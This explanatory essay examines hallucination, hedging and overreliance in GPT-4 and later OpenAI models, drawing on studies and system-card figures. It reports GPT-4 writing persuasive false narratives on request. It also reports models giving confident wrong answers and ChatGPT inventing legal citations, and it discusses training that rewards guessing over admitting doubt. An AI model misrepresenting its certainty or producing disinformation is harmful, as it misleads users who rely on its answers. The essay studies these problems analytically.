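In March 2023, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested GPT-4 by asking ChatGPT to write up 100 false narratives from NewsGuard's catalogue, for example as news articles or social media threads. GPT-4 complied with all 100, while the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT had complied with 80 of them in January. NewsGuard also judged GPT-4's versions more detailed and persuasive, with fewer disclaimers.

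This result supports OpenAI's warning that GPT-4 would be better at producing convincing falsehoods, but it doesn't measure hallucination. The user supplied the false claim and asked the model to produce it, so a model that follows instructions better will do worse. NewsGuard also licenses its catalogue to technology companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need such a catalogue.

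#### Do people catch the errors?

The best-known experiment on overreliance on GPT-4 involved 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave some of them a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong but a careful reader of the materials could solve it. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI answered correctly, compared with 70% of those with access to GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received a short training in how to use it.

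The consultants were skilled and had all the material they needed to catch the error, so the drop is hard to blame on ignorance. It was measured on a single task, chosen to make GPT-4 fail. On other tasks in the study, which were within GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used it worked better and faster. The consultants struggled to tell which kind of task they had, and the training apparently made them more willing to rely on GPT-4 without making them better at judging when they should.

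In 2023 a Manhattan lawyer faced sanctions for filing a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had made up.

### When hedging builds trust

OpenAI found that GPT-4 still tended to hedge. It reported that some of its early studies suggested this may lead people to rely on the model too much, because users "develop trust in the model's cautious approach". It did not describe those studies or give any figures from them. It added that people might pay less attention to hedges as they got used to them.

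The reasoning is plausible. If a chatbot qualifies some answers, people may assume that the rest are certain. If 15 of 100 answers are wrong and the model hedges 20 at random, about 12 of the 80 unhedged answers will be wrong, the same 15% as before. Users who treat the unhedged answers as verified are worse off than if the model had never hedged. If the 20 hedges instead cover 10 of the 15 errors, only 5 of the 80 unhedged answers (6%) are wrong, and the extra trust is mostly deserved.

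So the effect depends on whether the model hedges in the right places, and GPT-4 sometimes didn't. OpenAI found that some versions hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote, and that GPT-4-early generally hedged too much. The calibration errors on legal questions suggest the opposite fault, too little doubt where it was needed.

Experiments on readers suggest that a well-placed hedge reduces trust in the answer containing it. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers, though they still sometimes relied too much on its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

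Kim and colleagues measured how people react to expressed doubt in an experiment lasting minutes, so their finding can't settle OpenAI's concern, though it seems to contradict it. OpenAI was concerned that months of polite caution would change how people see the chatbot as a whole, including the answers it gives without any hedge.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) found that language models rarely expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When the models were prompted to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the answers they called confident were wrong. In the paper's experiments with people, users relied heavily on answers that expressed certainty, and similarly on answers with no marker of certainty or doubt.

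Zhou and colleagues also found that, in the human comparisons developers use for post-training, people tended to mark down texts that express uncertainty. A reward model trained on such comparisons would learn to score "I think it opened in 1932, but I'm not sure" below "It opened in 1932", even when the model giving the answer is unsure. If OpenAI's labellers had the same bias, its general comparisons worked against whatever GPT-4 learned about admitting doubt from the hallucination data.

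Length may have a similar effect to confident wording. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers, and that longer explanations made people more confident in them even when the answers were no more accurate. GPT-4's biographies were longer than ChatGPT's, with about 60% more facts.

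### Languages other than English

OpenAI said it designed, built and tested its safety measures mostly in English and "with a US-centric point of view". Most of the pre-training and post-training data was also in English. OpenAI mentioned some evidence that the measures carry over to other languages, but said nobody had tested this thoroughly. It published no hallucination results by language.

The technical report shows how GPT-4's accuracy varied by language. OpenAI had a machine translation service translate the MMLU questions and scored GPT-4 in English and 26 other languages. It got 85.5% right in English, 84.0% in Spanish, 78.5% in Swahili and 62.0% in Telugu. In 24 of those 26 languages, it beat GPT-3.5's score in English. Some of the drop from English may come from bad translations. A model that knows less in a language has more occasions to make things up in it, but MMLU is multiple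 choice, with four options per question, so these scores don't show how often GPT-4 would have done so.

*Multi-FAct* (Shafayat et al., 2024) tested this more directly by applying the FActScore method to biographies of national leaders that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in nine languages. The English biographies contained more facts and were more accurate than those in the other languages. The models also did better on leaders from Western countries.

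Islam and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, estimated hallucination rates for six families of open models in 30 languages. After adjusting for answer length, they found no correlation between a language's hallucination rate and the amount of text online in that language. The models wrote longer answers in languages with more online text, so those answers contained more hallucinated words in total.

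The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they tested different models on different questions, and the second had to rely on an automatic detector that is imperfect in many languages. They do suggest that the amount of training text doesn't reliably predict the hallucination rate. Only OpenAI could have tested whether GPT-4's training against hallucination worked in Telugu, because the test would require comparing GPT-4's Telugu answers with and without that training.

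### OpenAI's later models

Hallucination did not fall steadily after GPT-4, and web search makes the later numbers harder to compare. A model that searches the web writes from the pages it finds, so a test measures the search engine and how well the model reads those pages, as well as what the model knows.

#### Without search

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason at length before answering. Its system card for them included results on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about public figures, which the models answered without looking anything up:

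| Model | Right | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (the earlier reasoning model) | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

o3 gave more right answers than o1 and about twice as many hallucinated ones. OpenAI said this was because o3 makes more claims overall, but that it needed more research to understand the cause. The training of reasoning models is one possible cause, since rewards that give nothing for abstaining encourage guessing.

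The fact that o3 made more claims can't be the whole explanation. If both columns are shares of all the questions, o1 answered about 63% of them and o3 about 92%. o1 got 75% of its answers right, and o3 got 64%. The extra questions o3 answered may have been harder, as one would expect if o1 had declined the ones it was least sure about.

OpenAI's next generation reversed some of this by abstaining more, as GPT-5 Thinking Mini did on the SimpleQA questions.

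#### With search

OpenAI based its headline claims in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) on a test with web search switched on, using anonymised prompts representative of what people ask ChatGPT. GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. With extended reasoning, they were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain one.

Because o3 was unusually prone to hallucination, the larger of these gains partly reverses an earlier setback. Both models could search, though, so this is still a fair comparison of two products that people used.

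Searching the web helps a model less if it reads the results carelessly. *FActScore* had people check biographies written by Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, and by ChatGPT, which at the time did not. They found that 71.5% of Perplexity's facts were supported, against 58.3% of ChatGPT's. Perplexity's accuracy fell sharply for people seldom mentioned online. Its citations didn't indicate which sentences were supported, since 36.0% of the supported sentences had one and so did 37.6% of the unsupported ones. These results are from 2023, but they show why a link beside a claim shouldn't reassure readers who haven't opened it.

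#### Where OpenAI doesn't specify

OpenAI's announcements sometimes omit whether the model could search. In its GPT-5 post, for example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with reasoning hallucinated about six times less than o3, a cut of about 83%, on two public sets of open-ended questions, LongFact and the FActScore biographies. That would be a remarkable advance on biographies written from memory, where GPT-4 had barely improved on GPT-3.5, but less surprising if the model could search.

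The same post includes a test that resembles a closed-domain task with the source missing. OpenAI asked the models questions about charts after removing the images. o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Because a search couldn't have helped, this is better evidence than the web-based figures that GPT-5 had learned to detect missing information.

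In August 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on difficult medical, legal and financial questions as well as on the flagged and representative conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol again made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna improved by more than 60% on these questions, about twice its gain on the conversations. OpenAI didn't say whether the models could search the web.

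A model can make fewer errors by writing less. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, the average answer shrank from 1,922 characters with GPT-5.5 Instant to 1,514 with GPT-5.6 Sol, while the score rose. If answers to the factual prompts shrank by the same 21%, that would explain only a small part of the gain. For example, if each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing an error, and one with 16 claims has a 56% chance. That is a relative drop of about 13%, far less than 60%.

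OpenAI gave the underlying error rates only in a chart, and a 60% cut can leave a lot of errors. For example, if 30% of GPT-5.5 Instant's answers to these prompts had contained an error, 12% of GPT-5.6 Sol's would have. The prompts come from private conversations, so outside researchers can't rerun this test, though they could rerun the ones that used biographies and court cases.
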